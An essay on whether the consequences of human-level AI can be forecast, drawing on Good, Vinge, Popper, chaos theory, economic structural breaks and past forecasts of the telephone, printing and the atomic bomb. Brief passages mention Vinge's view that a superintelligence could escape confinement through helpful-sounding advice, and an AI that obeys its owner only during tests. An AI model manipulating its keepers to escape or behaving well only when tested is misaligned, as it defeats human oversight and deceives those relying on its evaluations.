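# Can the outcome of human-level AI be predicted?

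## What is being predicted, and why it might be unpredictable

Human-level AI is artificial intelligence that can do nearly all cognitive work at least as well as people can. Some of the largest technology companies are trying to build it, and people who have studied the question for years disagree about what would follow. Some foresee abundance, with an end to most disease and drudgery. Others foresee human extinction, or a world in which people no longer decide anything that matters. Still others expect a useful technology comparable to the internet and the smartphone. Many of them are confident, but they cannot all be right. If three forecasters each assign a probability of 0.9 to a different one of these outcomes, then whatever happens, at least two of them will have given it a probability of at most 0.1.

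Others reject all of these views and hold that nobody can know the outcome. The economist Tyler Cowen calls his version "radical agnosticism", and other writers compare the arrival of human-level AI to first contact with an alien civilisation. Judging this position requires being clear about what is supposed to be unpredictable.

### Arrival forecasts and outcome forecasts

An arrival forecast is a claim about when human-level AI will exist, and an outcome forecast is a claim about what the world will be like because it exists. They draw on different evidence, but people often treat them as one, for example when they argue that AI will soon cure ageing because it is improving fast.

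Forecasts of when human-level AI will arrive can use measured trends. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2026) combines three of them. Each year, computing power per dollar has grown by a factor of about 1.5, spending on hardware by about 2.5, and the efficiency of algorithms by about 3. Multiplying these gives 11.25, which the paper rounds down to tenfold annual growth in "effective compute", or a factor of ten billion over a decade if nothing slows. The paper does not claim that this fixes a date, and it warns that errors in a growth rate compound until the median forecast may be of little use to a decision-maker.

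Still, people forecasting when human-level AI will arrive have a trend to extrapolate. People forecasting its outcome have no comparable data, because on many accounts human-level AI does not exist yet. A forecaster can get the year right and the consequences badly wrong, or the reverse.

### Human-level AI and superintelligence

Superintelligence is AI far more capable than people at nearly all cognitive work. The gap between human-level AI and superintelligence depends on how each is defined. Genewein and colleagues set the bar for human-level AI at the median person's performance on most cognitive tasks, which is easier to reach than "nearly all cognitive work". They expect a superintelligence to reliably outperform tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who spend ten years on a single problem with the technology of 2010, and to do so in perhaps a tenth of the time.

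A good deal of apparent disagreement about outcomes comes from this gap. One person may predict modest effects from a machine as able as a typical office worker, while another predicts disaster from a machine that outthinks whole research fields. These predictions conflict only if the first machine leads quickly to the second.

In late 2026, people disagree about whether anyone has already built human-level AI, which the industry usually calls artificial general intelligence (AGI). When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September, the company's president, Greg Brockman, spoke of "the AGI era", and Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, said that AGI had arrived. The AGI Society (2026) pointed out in *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI by NVIDIA CEO Jensen Huang* that neither man named a definition or a test. On ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar interactive environments that come without instructions,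 Astra scored 62.7% in the standard set-up and 99.9% with an adapter that preserves its reasoning between requests. On 20 November, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, a conjecture of 1859 about the distribution of prime numbers. The proof is 17 million lines of code in Lean, a language in which a computer can check each logical step. A day later, the Lean and Mathlib communities certified it as correct in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), but they did not certify who produced it. Alpöge's own account, which the Hindustan Times reported in *Anthropic mathematician claims he and Claude proved Riemann Hypothesis*, is that he found the general method and Anthropic's model Claude supplied the crucial steps. Elon Musk concluded that superintelligence had arrived. Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist,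 replied that no AI yet has full self-driving, which most 17-year-olds learn in 20 hours of practice, and that no robot comes close to an eight-year-old. NDTV noted in *AI's Mathematical Feat Sparks Superintelligence Debate Between Elon Musk, AI 'Godfather'* (2026) that researchers have no agreed threshold for AGI or superintelligence.

The disagreement is partly about machines whose abilities are very uneven, and partly about what "human-level" means. LeCun's examples involve moving through the physical world, so someone who counts only cognitive work could set most of them aside. What counts as evidence about outcomes also depends on the threshold. Anyone who dates human-level AI to September 2026 already has a few months of consequences to examine, and those months have brought neither paradise nor extinction. Anyone who sets a higher threshold has no outcomes to observe yet.

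### Three families of outcome

*Utopian* outcomes bring very large and lasting benefits. *Catastrophic* outcomes are human extinction or the permanent loss of human control. An outcome would therefore be catastrophic if people survived in comfort but could never again decide their own future. *Inert* outcomes involve little effect beyond that of an ordinary technology, which can still be large. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor describe AI as a "normal technology", which Genewein and colleagues take to mean that its effects will be profound but no larger than those of the internet or smartphones, and will arrive at a pace to which societies can adapt.

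Some outcomes don't fit well into any of the three families, such as a world in which AI makes a few countries immensely rich and leaves the rest where they were.

"Inert" is also ambiguous. It can describe an AI that does little unless someone asks it to, or an AI whose effects on society are ordinary. An inert outcome is inert only in the second sense, and neither sense implies the other. Genewein and colleagues estimate that if computing costs fall fourfold each year, a job that costs a billion dollars today will cost just under a thousand dollars in ten years. At that price, an AI that never acts without instructions could still upend the market for cognitive work, because people would supply the initiative. Conversely, an AI with plans of its own might change little if laws, slow institutions or a shortage of electricity constrained it.

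### Terms for uncertain forecasts

A *credence* is a degree of belief, expressed as a probability from 0 to 1. Someone who thinks rain is a little more likely than not might have a credence of 0.6 that it will rain. *Calibration* is how closely stated probabilities match how often the events happen. A forecaster is well calibrated at 70% if it rains on about seven in ten of the days to which she gave a 70% chance of rain.

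A *reference class* is the set of past cases that someone treats as comparable to a new case in order to forecast it. For example, a couple planning a new kitchen might ask how long their neighbours' kitchens took. The *base rate* is how often an outcome occurred within the class. If eight of ten neighbours' kitchens were finished late, the base rate of lateness is 0.8. *Deep uncertainty* is a situation in which people cannot agree on the model, the probabilities or even the list of outcomes. Parents face it when they argue over which trade a newborn should learn for a working life that ends seventy years from now.

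Human-level AI makes it hard to check calibration, choose a reference class, or extrapolate from past data. Calibration can be measured only over many forecasts, and the first human-level AI can arrive only once. Choosing a reference class is a worse problem, because the data don't show which class is right. A forecaster who groups human-level AI with electricity and the personal computer gets a base rate of zero for human extinction. Grouping it with the appearance of humans among the other apes leaves only one case, which turned out badly for several of the other apes. A forecaster who expects a *technological break*, a change after which the relationships that fitted past data no longer hold, will distrust both classes.

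### Good's ultraintelligent machine

The idea of such a break in connection with AI goes back at least to 1965 and the British statistician Irving John Good. Good's *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* opens with a forecast that the survival of man "depends on the early construction of an ultra-intelligent machine". He defined this as a machine that can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever. Designing machines is one of those activities, he argued, so an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines than people can. There would then "unquestionably" be an "intelligence explosion" that left human intelligence far behind, and the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention that people need ever make.

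Later writers often cut the sentence off at that point, as *The Singularity May Never Be Near* (2016) does. The mathematician and science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge includes the rest in *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993), which adds the condition that the machine is docile enough to tell people how to keep it under control. The full sentence therefore leaves open whether the last invention will serve people or succeed them.

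The first step of the argument is close to true by definition, since a machine that beats people at everything intellectual also beats them at designing machines. The explosion is not true by definition, because the machine's successor may be only slightly better or take a long time to build, and each improvement may take more effort than the one before. Genewein and colleagues observe that friction in finite systems usually turns runaway growth into an S-shaped curve. They add that nobody knows when growth will start to slow in AI research, whose automation has only just begun.

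*All quotes from Irving John Good's*, on organism.earth, reproduces two more sentences from Good's paper. In one, he thought it "more probable than not" that someone would build the machine within the twentieth century, which did not happen. In the other, he thought the machine would transform society "in an unimaginable way". He therefore declined to predict the outcome, although he had begun the paper by saying that human survival depended on the machine.

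### Vinge's opaque wall

Vinge made a thesis out of an adjective Good had used in passing. In a 1983 essay, which *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) quotes, he wrote that creating intelligences greater than our own would be a transition "as impenetrable as the knotted space-time at the center of a black hole". Stewart Brand's *The Singularity* (1999) recounts that the characters in Vinge's mid-1980s novels call this transition a place "where extrapolation breaks down".

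*The Singularity Controversy, Part I* (2016) explains that the astronomical image combines two ideas. Nobody outside a black hole's event horizon can see in, and nothing that crosses it can come back. When Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, wrote in 2025 that "we are past the event horizon", he meant the point of no return. Vinge's thesis concerns the first idea, that we can't see what lies beyond. Irreversibility doesn't make a change unpredictable, since many irreversible changes, such as ageing, are easy to foresee.

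Vinge gave the full statement in his 1993 essay, written for a symposium that NASA's Lewis Research Center co-sponsored. He named four routes to greater-than-human intelligence: computers that "wake up", large networks that do so, close links between people and machines, and biological improvement of the human brain. He thought the first people to feel the effect were writers of "hard" science fiction, who try to work out in detail what technology will do. They had once set their wildest fantasies millions of years ahead, but now they felt "an opaque wall across the future" that was close. He called the event a point "where our models must be discarded and a new reality rules". He wrote that he had only analogies to offer for what happens a month or two afterwards, or even a day or two.

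Yet the essay makes many predictions. Vinge writes in the abstract that within thirty years people will have the means to create superhuman intelligence, and that "shortly after, the human era will be ended". He would be surprised if such intelligence arrived before 2005 or after 2030. He argues that if it can be created, it will be, because each advance in automation is so advantageous that a country that bans it only lets another get there first. He also calls confining the machine "intrinsically impractical", because a mind running a million times faster than its keepers would, over some years of its own time, think of helpful-sounding advice that would also set it free.

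He was far less sure whether the result would be good, and his sketches cover all three families of outcome. Human extinction is one possibility, and perhaps not the most frightening. In his best case, people become their own successors and live as long as the universe allows, while those who stay unaltered are treated benignly and perhaps given "the appearance of being masters of godlike slaves". People who only appear to be masters have lost control, so part of this best case is a catastrophe by the definition above. In the inert case, machines never wake up, hardware improvement levels off in the early 2000s, and the world gets a golden age that is also an end of progress. He gave no probabilities for any of these.

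### Whether the wall and the predictions fit together

One can consistently predict the date of the Singularity, or claim that it is inevitable, while holding that what follows is unpredictable. Both claims concern what engineers, companies and governments do before the Singularity, when the old models still apply. Brand noticed that enthusiasts who called the future beyond the Singularity drastically unpredictable nevertheless agreed that it would arrive around 2035.

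The end of the human era is a different kind of claim, because it describes what happens after the singularity. Vinge argues that an ultraintelligent machine would be no more humanity's tool than humans are the tools of rabbits, robins or chimpanzees. That generalises from how more intelligent animals have dealt with less intelligent ones, so if our models must be discarded, this generalisation should be discarded too.

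Defenders of the view that the outcome is unpredictable can fall back on a weaker claim, that we can foresee the outline but not the details. An amateur playing a chess grandmaster can't predict the grandmaster's moves but can predict who will win. Writers on AI use the term *Vingean uncertainty* for being unsure what a more capable agent will do while being fairly sure what result it will achieve. Under this weaker claim, it is coherent to say both that humans will no longer be in charge and that nobody can tell what their successors will do.

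The chess example works, though, because everybody knows the grandmaster wants to win. Good's docile machine would not compete against its makers. To conclude that superior intelligence will end the human era, Vinge needs a premise about what the machine will aim at, or about how humans will compete to unleash it, and he has to defend that premise using what can be known before such a machine exists.

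In a comment on Vinge that *Unpredictability of AI* (2019) quotes, the philosopher Nick Bostrom doubted that the future beyond the break would be unpredictable. He suggested that the world might be likely to settle into one of a few "attractors", states that a system drifts towards from many different starting points. Forecasters could then list the possible outcomes without tracing the path to any of them. A wall that hid everything would rule out such a list, along with utopian, catastrophic and inert forecasts and the forecast that the human era will end. Some outcome forecasts may survive if the wall hides only the details, and which ones do depends on how much of today's knowledge would still hold on the other side.

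## Why a technological break defeats extrapolation

Much of what people claim to know about the future comes from extending trends. A forecaster fits a relationship to past data, such as fifty years of a country's economic growth, and assumes that the relationship will persist. If growth has averaged 2% a year, with a standard deviation (a measure of scatter) of 1 percentage point, she projects 2% for next year, with an error band of two standard deviations on either side, from 0% to 4%. About 95% of past years fall inside this band if the scatter follows a bell curve, and about 95% of future years will too, as long as the relationship persists.

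A forecaster can learn a lot about the average and the scatter from fifty years of data, but not whether the relationship will persist, because all of the data come from before any future break.

### When the average moves

Suppose that average growth drops to −3% while the scatter stays the same. Growth next year will probably lie between −5% and −1%. The forecaster's band still runs from 0% to 4%, and growth will fall inside it about once in 740 years. The band accurately measured the scatter around the old average but did not account for the chance that the average itself would change.

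The economists Clements and Hendry (2010), in *Forecasting from Mis-specified Models in the Presence of Unanticipated Location Shifts*, call such a move a location shift and regard it as the main cause of systematic forecast failure. A model that leaves out something relevant will be less accurate, but its errors roughly cancel out as long as the averages stay the same. After a location shift, the errors are all in the same direction, and they continue until somebody changes the model.

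Hendry (2017), in *Imperfect Knowledge, Unpredictability and the Failures of Modern Macroeconomics*, distinguishes a location shift, in which the average of a distribution moves, from two milder kinds of unpredictability. A roulette player knows the odds but can't predict the next number. An investor may face a "fat-tailed" distribution, in which extreme values occasionally occur at unpredictable times. Both know the distribution they are drawing from, whereas after a location shift people are drawing from one they have never seen. During the 2008 financial crisis, investment managers complained of repeated events that were each many standard deviations from the past average. A run of such events in the same direction is very unlikely under a fat-tailed distribution, but ordinary if the average has moved.

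A common method of forecasting American output, which projects each quarter from the quarters before it, also failed in the same crisis. Hendry shows that it kept forecasting rising output while output was falling sharply. Models of this type forecast a return to a long-run average after every disturbance, and this one kept forecasting a return to the pre-crisis average.

After a break, economists can reduce their forecast errors once they have seen a few large ones, for example by adding the latest error to the next forecast. But this correction needs data from after the break, and if human-level AI turns out catastrophically, there might be nobody left to make it.

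Clements and Hendry add that whether a break occurs depends on the model as much as on the world. If a model includes a term of the right size that switches on at the moment of the shift, the model already accounts for the change and no break occurs. So anyone asking whether human-level AI will be a break has to say which relationship would fail.

### Farmers forecasting factories

The largest breaks on record may be those in the growth of the whole world economy. The economist Hanson (2000), in *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes*, took estimates of world output over two million years and fitted them with a few periods of steady exponential growth, which he calls modes. One version of his model simply adds the modes together:

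| Mode | Output doubles every | Growth in a century |
|---|---|---|
| Hunting | 230,000 years | 0.03% |
| Farming | 860 years | 8% |
| Unnamed, dominant from about 1730 | 58 years | 3.3-fold |
| Industry, dominant from about 1903 | 15 years | 100-fold |

The last column is calculated from the doubling times. An economy that doubles every 15 years doubles 6.7 times in a century, so it grows by a factor of about 100 (2^6.7).

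A forecaster in 1700 with all of Hanson's data up to that year would have found that output had doubled every 860 years for more than six thousand years, and would have projected growth of 27% by 2000. She could have added an error band based on the many plagues, wars, and rises and falls of empires in the data. But world output grew 37-fold in the twentieth century alone, far outside any band derived from the ups and downs of farming societies.

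A forecaster in 1900 would have done much better. When Hanson fitted the same model using only data up to 1900, it gave a 35-fold increase over the next century, close to the actual 37. But by 1900 the industrial transition had been under way for generations, so this successful forecast was made from the middle of a break. Even then, the result depended on the form of the model. Hanson prefers a version in which an old mode and a new one can reinforce or displace each other, which allows for slower transitions. That version gave only a 22-fold increase, because it put the arrival of the full industrial mode forty years too late.

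Hanson then extrapolates from the past jumps in growth to what another jump of similar size would look like. In his preferred version, the next growth mode would double output every 1.3 to 2.3 weeks. In May 2000 he thought it "hard to escape the conclusion" that a dramatic change was likely within a century. By December, in the abstract of his revised paper, he had softened this to "weakly suggests". The softer wording fits the evidence better, because two or three past jumps are a weak basis for predicting the size of the next, and the estimate for the earliest depends on guesses about the Stone Age population.

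A forecaster who expects a jump still assumes that the pattern of past jumps will continue. Others have seen a different pattern in similar data. Earlier researchers fitted world population with a continuously accelerating curve, which reached infinity on the date in the title of their 1960 paper, Friday, 13 November 2026. When Hanson fitted such a curve to world output, it reached infinity in 2004.

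### Popper's argument about knowledge

The philosopher Karl Popper thought he could show that predicting history is impossible on logical grounds, whatever the data look like. *Can we predict the future course of history?* sets out the proof from the preface that Popper wrote in 1957 for *The Poverty of Historicism*:

1. The growth of human knowledge strongly influences the course of history.
2. Nobody can predict the future growth of scientific knowledge by rational or scientific methods.
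3. Therefore nobody can predict the future course of history.

Few people would dispute the first premise. The second is compelling if it concerns the content of discoveries, because anyone who could say today exactly what a physicist will discover in ten years would already have made the discovery.

But people can sometimes predict features of the growth of knowledge other than its content. Hanson notes that the number of scientific journals doubled about every 15 years from around 1750. An observer in 1850 could have extended that trend with some success without knowing anything about relativity or DNA. Scientists can also predict that no one will discover certain things, such as how to build a machine that produces energy from nothing. The second premise is therefore too strong.

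Popper's conclusion is also broader than his premises allow. If unpredictable knowledge strongly influences history, the parts of history that depend on it are unpredictable, but other parts may be unaffected. The argument also concerns unconditional predictions. A conditional claim such as "if this continues, wages will fall" can be true even if a later invention stops it from continuing. An article on Popper in Mises Wire, the online magazine of the free-market Mises Institute, mentions the objection that Karl Marx, one of Popper's targets, described tendencies and never claimed they were inevitable.

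Within those limits, Popper's argument applies especially strongly to human-level AI, because such AI would produce new knowledge, perhaps very fast. Nobody can confidently forecast what cures it would find, or what researchers will have learned about controlling it by the time it matters, because both depend on discoveries that nobody has made yet.

Popper's second argument, in a passage reproduced by the decision-making website Farnam Street, was that human history is a single process, with no other civilisation to compare it with. He argued that watching a single caterpillar, however carefully, will not help anyone foresee that it will become a butterfly. Biologists can predict the change because they have watched other caterpillars. Hanson would presumably reply that this one history contains several transitions. That helps, but we still have no other civilisation to compare ours with.

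### Pinball and the limits of precision

Prediction sometimes fails even when the laws governing a system are fully known. This happens in chaotic systems, where tiny differences in the starting state grow exponentially. *You Can't Predict a Game of Pinball* (Heninger, 2023) works through an example with three round bumpers, each with a radius of 2 cm, at least 5 cm apart.

Two possible paths of the ball that differ by a tiny distance d strike a bumper at slightly different points. Because the bumper's surface is curved, the paths leave in slightly different directions, with an angle of at least 2d/R between them. When they reach the next bumper, they are at least (2L/R)d = 5d apart. After N bounces, the gap is at least 5^N d. If d is the width of an atom, a ten-billionth of a metre, the gap reaches 2.4 cm after 12 bounces. One path may then hit the centre of a bumper that the other misses.

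More intelligence doesn't help predict the ball's path, and better instruments help very little. Someone who measures the ball's position to within a tenth of a millimetre can predict its path for three bounces. Measuring it a million times more precisely, to within the width of an atom, would let her predict fewer than nine more.

AI Impacts, the research group that published the calculation, contrasts pinball with noughts and crosses, which people already play perfectly, and with chess, which machines have long played better than people. No intelligence could plan a long series of pinball bounces, yet some people are much better at the game than others. Heninger explains that professionals keep the ball out of the bumpers, catch it on the flippers and send it up ramps where its path is predictable.

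*Chaos alone is no bar to superintelligence* objects that arguments from chaos against superintelligence prove too much, because the same reasoning would show that humans can't carry out plans either. People evidently can, by steering around what they can't predict. Chaos alone may not rule out forecasting the outcome of human-level AI either. Small accidents could well decide which company builds it first, or which week somebody notices a fault in it, but the mathematics of chaos doesn't show whether they also decide between utopia and catastrophe. Such accidents may matter less if the future has attractors, as Bostrom suggested.

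### Forecasts that change what they predict

People read forecasts and act on them. Hendry finds that most of the sudden shifts in British economic growth since the Second World War coincided with major policy changes, almost all of them unexpected. Governments cause some of the breaks that forecasters fail to foresee, sometimes in response to a forecast.

A published forecast can change the outcome it predicts, but a forecaster can sometimes account for this effect. Suppose, for example, that the risk of an AI disaster is 0.4 if nobody takes precautions, and that a published forecast f makes people careful enough to reduce the risk to 0.4 × (1 − f). If a forecaster announces 0.4, the risk falls to 0.24 and her forecast is wrong. But she can find a forecast that stays correct after people react to it by solving f = 0.4 × (1 − f), which gives about 0.29.

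Suppose instead that the government bans the dangerous work only if the forecast risk is 0.3 or higher, and that the ban cuts the true risk from 0.4 to 0.05. Any number the forecaster publishes will then be wrong, because a forecast below 0.3 leaves the risk at 0.4, and a forecast of 0.3 or higher reduces it to 0.05.

She can still truthfully say that the risk is 0.4 without a ban and 0.05 with one. Conditional forecasts like this remain valid when unconditional ones fail, and they are also more useful to the government. But most public claims about human-level AI are unconditional, and the people who make them often have a stake in the response. Evans, in *Ways to think about AGI* (2024), suspects some companies of stressing the danger of AI to keep competitors out while they build it as fast as they can.

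### What a capability trend leaves out

Trends in AI capability can be very regular, so people may try to predict the consequences of AI by extrapolating them. One example is the price of reaching a fixed score on a benchmark, a standard test for AI models. Genewein and colleagues cite two estimates of how fast this price has fallen since 2023. One is five- to tenfold a year, and the other is an average of thirteenfold a year across tests of reasoning, mathematics and science.

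Extending the trend for just five years already produces a wide range of prices. A job that costs a million dollars today would cost $320 if prices fell fivefold each year and about $2.70 if they fell thirteenfold. Even if one of these forecasts turned out to be exactly right, we could not tell from it who would benefit.

For the same price of computing, competition will pass most of the saving on to customers if many firms sell interchangeable AI, but a firm with the only system good enough for the job can keep much of the saving as profit. Genewein and colleagues expect suppliers of today's abilities to become interchangeable, except in contests such as cyber-defence, where cheaper AI leads both attackers and defenders to use far more of it. They also point out that any tasks that still need people will become bottlenecks. They say only that working out what all this would do to jobs and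 the economy "requires further assumptions".

The trend contains even less information about control. A benchmark score measures how many answers were right. An AI that always follows its owner's instructions and an AI that follows them only during tests can get the same score, at the same price, on the same date. Even a perfect fit to twenty years of such scores would therefore not help us predict whether people will be in charge.

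The earlier step from computing power to capability is also uncertain. Genewein and colleagues say that steady exponential growth in effective compute could produce anything from linear to exponential growth in what AI can do. Scaling laws, which relate the computing used in training to performance, have been accurate over limited ranges, though some have failed.

Evans compares AI development with the Apollo programme, whose engineers had a theory of gravity and knew how far away the Moon was. He argues that AI developers can see their models improving, but without a theory of intelligence they don't know how far the models are from human-level ability and can't extrapolate to it. Part of this argument is out of date, because researchers can now combine many different tests into a single scale, which Genewein and colleagues consider a sound basis for extrapolating capability. But such a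 scale still doesn't provide a theory of what the tests leave out. Evans himself expects AI to become "just" more software, and he admits that he prefers this answer. If the lack of a theory undermines confident forecasts of transformation, it also undermines his forecast.

### What survives a break

When one relationship breaks, others can still hold. Models of output failed badly in the 2008–09 recession, when British output fell by about 6%, but models of unemployment did well. A link between unemployment, interest rates and growth that had lasted for about 150 years held through the crisis.

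Physical limits are the constraints most likely to still hold after human-level AI arrives. If output doubled every 2.3 weeks, as in one of Hanson's scenarios, it would grow almost seven-million-fold each year. No supply of energy and materials could support that for long, and Hanson expects such growth to hit fundamental limits within a few decades at most. The limit on pinball also holds for every possible player. An AI of any ability needs chips and electricity, so whoever controls those has some influence over it, at least until the AI can get them by itself.

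Incentives may still apply after the break as well. In IEEE Spectrum's *Economics Of The Singularity* (2008), Hanson uses ordinary economics to analyze what follows it. He pictures all tasks as a landscape, with those where people most outperform machines on the highest ground and a rising sea covering those that machines do better. When machines take over a task, they lower the pay of the people who used to do it but raise the value of the tasks that remain. Mass-produced cars, for example, lowered the pay of stable hands and raised that of car designers. So far the second effect has mostly been larger. If the sea covers everything, though, no tasks remain to gain value, and most people can't live on their wages, but owners of land and of machine businesses grow richer about as fast as the economy does.

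This is a real forecast of an outcome, and nobody needs to know what the machines will be thinking to make it. But it depends on property rights persisting, because owners gain from the growth only if courts, police and the machines keep respecting their ownership. Assuming this means assuming that people keep control of the most important institutions, which is a large part of what the forecast was supposed to settle. Supply and demand are more robust than most social regularities, but Vinge's doubt about whether our models will hold after the break applies to property law too.

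### Is there evidence that human-level AI would be a break?

World output grew fairly steadily from 1950 to 2003, according to IEEE Spectrum, and no single technology visibly changed the trend, even though computers spread during that period. This record is evidence against expecting the next invention to change it.

Economic growth has clearly sped up over the long run. Cold Takes' *A note on historical economic growth* says that this could reflect either continuous acceleration or the emergence of a new mode of growth, and that only the second explanation raises the question of whether a still faster mode might follow. The data are too poor to decide between them. Coefficient Giving's *Could advanced AI drive explosive economic growth* argues that this uncertainty leaves some probability of another speed-up, since the growth rate has increased greatly over history, though it has been roughly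 constant since 1900.

The more direct argument comes from growth theory. In most of the models that Coefficient Giving reviews, machines that can replace workers make growth explosive, because output pays for more machines, which produce more output. The Foundation for American Innovation's *The limits to explosive growth* replies that this depends on whether one parameter is above a threshold. Suppose output is proportional to capital K raised to a power α, where capital includes the AI workers, and people invest a fixed share of output. Capital's growth rate is then proportional to K raised to the power α − 1. If α is 1, the growth rate is constant. If α is above 1, it accelerates towards infinity, and if α is below 1, diminishing returns gradually reduce it.

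The reply is correct about the very long run, but it weakens the argument less than it seems to. With α at 0.95, capital has to grow a millionfold before its growth rate falls by half, so an economy could go through an enormous break before diminishing returns slowed it much. The knife-edge rules out confidence in infinite growth, but physical limits had already ruled that out. A stronger reason for doubt is the assumption that machines can replace nearly all workers in practice, including those whose jobs are protected by law and habit. Slow adoption could spread a break over so long a period that it looks like gradual change.

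Genewein and colleagues think a series of large changes may be more likely than a single break when human-level AI arrives. Each change might disrupt different relationships, so scientific output could depart from its trend years before wages do.

Hanson's landscape shows how a smooth trend can lead to a sudden break. If many human jobs are about equally hard for machines, the land has a wide plateau just above the sea. The water can rise steadily for decades with little effect, and then a further small rise floods the whole plateau. An economist who had measured only the water level could fit the trend very well and still have no warning of the flood. She would also need to measure, task by task, how much of the land lies just above the water.

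## How earlier forecasts turned out

People have forecast the effects of new technologies for centuries, and many of those forecasts are now old enough to check. AI forecasting has a much shorter record, but some predictions of what AI systems would be able to do by a given date can already be checked.

### What people expected of the telephone

In 1976, the political scientist Ithiel de Sola Pool and his students at MIT collected forecasts of the telephone's social effects made between Alexander Graham Bell's 1876 patent and the Second World War. They compared the forecasts with what had happened and asked why some had been accurate and others had not. Pool published the full study in 1983 as *Forecasting the Telephone*.

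According to Elon University's summary of Pool's findings, people expected the telephone to strengthen democracy, take business from the post office, let people move out of the cities, change how wars are fought, reduce loneliness, spoil the art of writing, foster world peace, and help both criminals and the police. With so many forecasts, some were bound to be right. They also closely match later predictions about the internet, which suggests that many forecasters were describing their hopes and fears about better communication in general.

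Some of the best forecasts about the telephone came from the people building it. In 1878, when many telephones still came in pairs joined by a single wire, Bell wrote to the backers of a British telephone company. He described a network like those for gas and water, with branch lines running into houses and shops and a central office connecting any subscriber to any other. Telephone companies later built roughly that. Pool thought such forecasters did well because they combined technical knowledge with a sense of what customers would pay for. Bell and his associates may also have done well because they could make their own forecasts come true. The prediction that the telephone would defeat crime came from journalists and reformers, not from the telephone's developers or experts on policing.

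Technical knowledge helped much less in predicting effects on society. John J. Carty, later AT&T's chief engineer, suggested in 1891 that people would one day telephone without wires. He also foresaw a worldwide telephone system, but he thought it would force all peoples to adopt a common language, or at least a common understanding of languages, and would join them in one brotherhood.

Many people also misjudged how the telephone would be used. As American Heritage's *Hindsight, Foresight, and No Sight* recounts, it seemed natural in a world without radio to treat the telephone as a way of broadcasting. Bell impressed the judges at the Philadelphia exhibition of 1876 with a recitation of Hamlet's soliloquy over the telephone. In 1893, Theodore Puskas started a telephone newspaper in Hungary that read out news and share prices by day and carried concerts and plays in the evening. It gained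 more than six thousand subscribers, so expecting this use was reasonable. Radio then did the same job better, and anyone forecasting the future of telephone broadcasting would have had to forecast radio too.

Pool warned against judging these forecasters too harshly, because "post-diction is almost as hard as prediction". He argued, for example, that the telephone had helped to create both the skyscraper, by letting thousands of office workers communicate without messengers, and the suburb, by letting people live and work further apart. Since one effect concentrates a city and the other spreads it out, a forecaster in 1876 would have had to work out which would be stronger. Even with a century of evidence, it is hard to say how much the telephone contributed to either.

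### Right about the machine, wrong about the consequences

In 1968, a group of experts published forecasts of the world fifty years later. The historian Jill Lepore reviewed them in 2018. The Frailest Thing's *What Can We Learn From Past Visions of the Technological Future?* (2018) quotes her conclusion that most of the machines they predicted had been invented, but that most had "consequences wildly different from those anticipated in 1968". J. R. Pierce of Bell Labs correctly predicted that people would send pictures and text, and operate distant computers, almost as widely as they used the telephone, but he wrote that he could not guess what "all this will do to the world".

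Pool, one of the contributors, predicted that a researcher at a console would be able to combine people's shopping, school and social security records. He left open whether the researcher would have the legal right to do so. This was sensible, because the technical possibility followed from trends in computing, while the legal right depended on legislators and courts that had not yet considered the matter.

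Forecasters sometimes correctly predict what people will do with a new technology but are wrong about which technology they will use. A 1982 report, which the Pew Research Center later reviewed, predicted that by 1998 many American homes would have teletext or videotex, services that delivered text to a television or a special terminal. It also predicted that people would use these services for messages, shopping, finding information and monitoring things remotely. Most homes never got videotex, but by 1998 many people were doing several of these things on the internet. These uses could be foreseen because people already wanted to send messages and buy things. Wants that people develop only after they have the technology are harder to foresee.

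### Did nobody foresee the effects of printing?

Some people at the time foresaw part of what the printing press would do, though it is often cited as proof that the effects of a great invention are unforeseeable. Anderson (2005) writes in *Why Predictions Matter* that printing, like radio and television after it, led people at the time to predict its effects. In 1485, about thirty years after Gutenberg printed his Bible, the archbishop of Mainz, Berthold von Henneberg, banned printing unapproved German translations of Greek or Latin books in his territory. He feared that uneducated readers would misunderstand religious texts. In 1517, Martin Luther began the dispute that split the Western Church, and he and his followers spread their case in cheap German pamphlets.

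The archbishop foresaw that printing would weaken the clergy's control over who read what, but he did not predict that this would lead to the Reformation, its wars, and half of Germany leaving his Church. Other forecasts from the time were poor. In 1492, the abbot Johannes Trithemius urged monks to keep copying by hand, partly because he doubted that printed paper would last as long as parchment. Nobody seems to have foreseen newspapers or scientific journals.

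People who saw the arrival of printing foresaw some of its immediate effects on institutions they knew well, but missed the effects that depended on institutions nobody had founded yet. Many forecasts of AI's effects on jobs or elections likewise concern immediate effects on familiar institutions, while a forecast of the world a century after human-level AI depends on institutions that don't exist yet.

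### The atomic bomb and recombinant DNA

In March 1940, the physicists Otto Frisch and Rudolf Peierls, refugees working in Birmingham, wrote a memorandum for the British government on the possibility of a uranium bomb. They calculated that about 600 grams of the rare isotope uranium-235 would be enough for a chain reaction, in which each splitting atom releases neutrons that split others. They estimated that a 5-kilogram bomb would release as much energy as several thousand tons of dynamite.

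They also forecast that the explosion would destroy the centre of a big city, and that radioactive material would drift with the wind and go on killing people afterwards. They expected that no shelter would protect large numbers of people. They thought the bomb might be unsuitable for Britain to use because it would kill so many civilians, and that the best defence against an enemy who had one would be to threaten to retaliate with another. Five years later, the Hiroshima bomb exploded with the force of about 15,000 tons of TNT.

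Frisch and Peierls estimated the critical mass of a bare sphere of uranium-235 at about 600 grams. The true figure is about 50 kilograms, some eighty times higher, and they missed it because they had to guess how readily the atoms split. Their conclusion that a bomb was possible still held, because an aircraft can carry 50 kilograms of uranium, though the bomb was far more expensive. The forecast would have failed only if the critical mass had been many tons.

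In February 1975, about 140 people, most of them biologists, met at Asilomar in California to discuss the dangers of recombinant DNA, a new technique for splicing genes from one organism into another. Some feared that a gut bacterium carrying genes from a tumour virus might escape from a laboratory and spread cancer. The scientists had already agreed to put off the riskiest experiments, and at Asilomar they recommended stricter safeguards for experiments they judged riskier. No such epidemic occurred, and in 2008 Paul Berg, one of the organisers, wrote that researchers had done countless experiments since the meeting without a reported incident.

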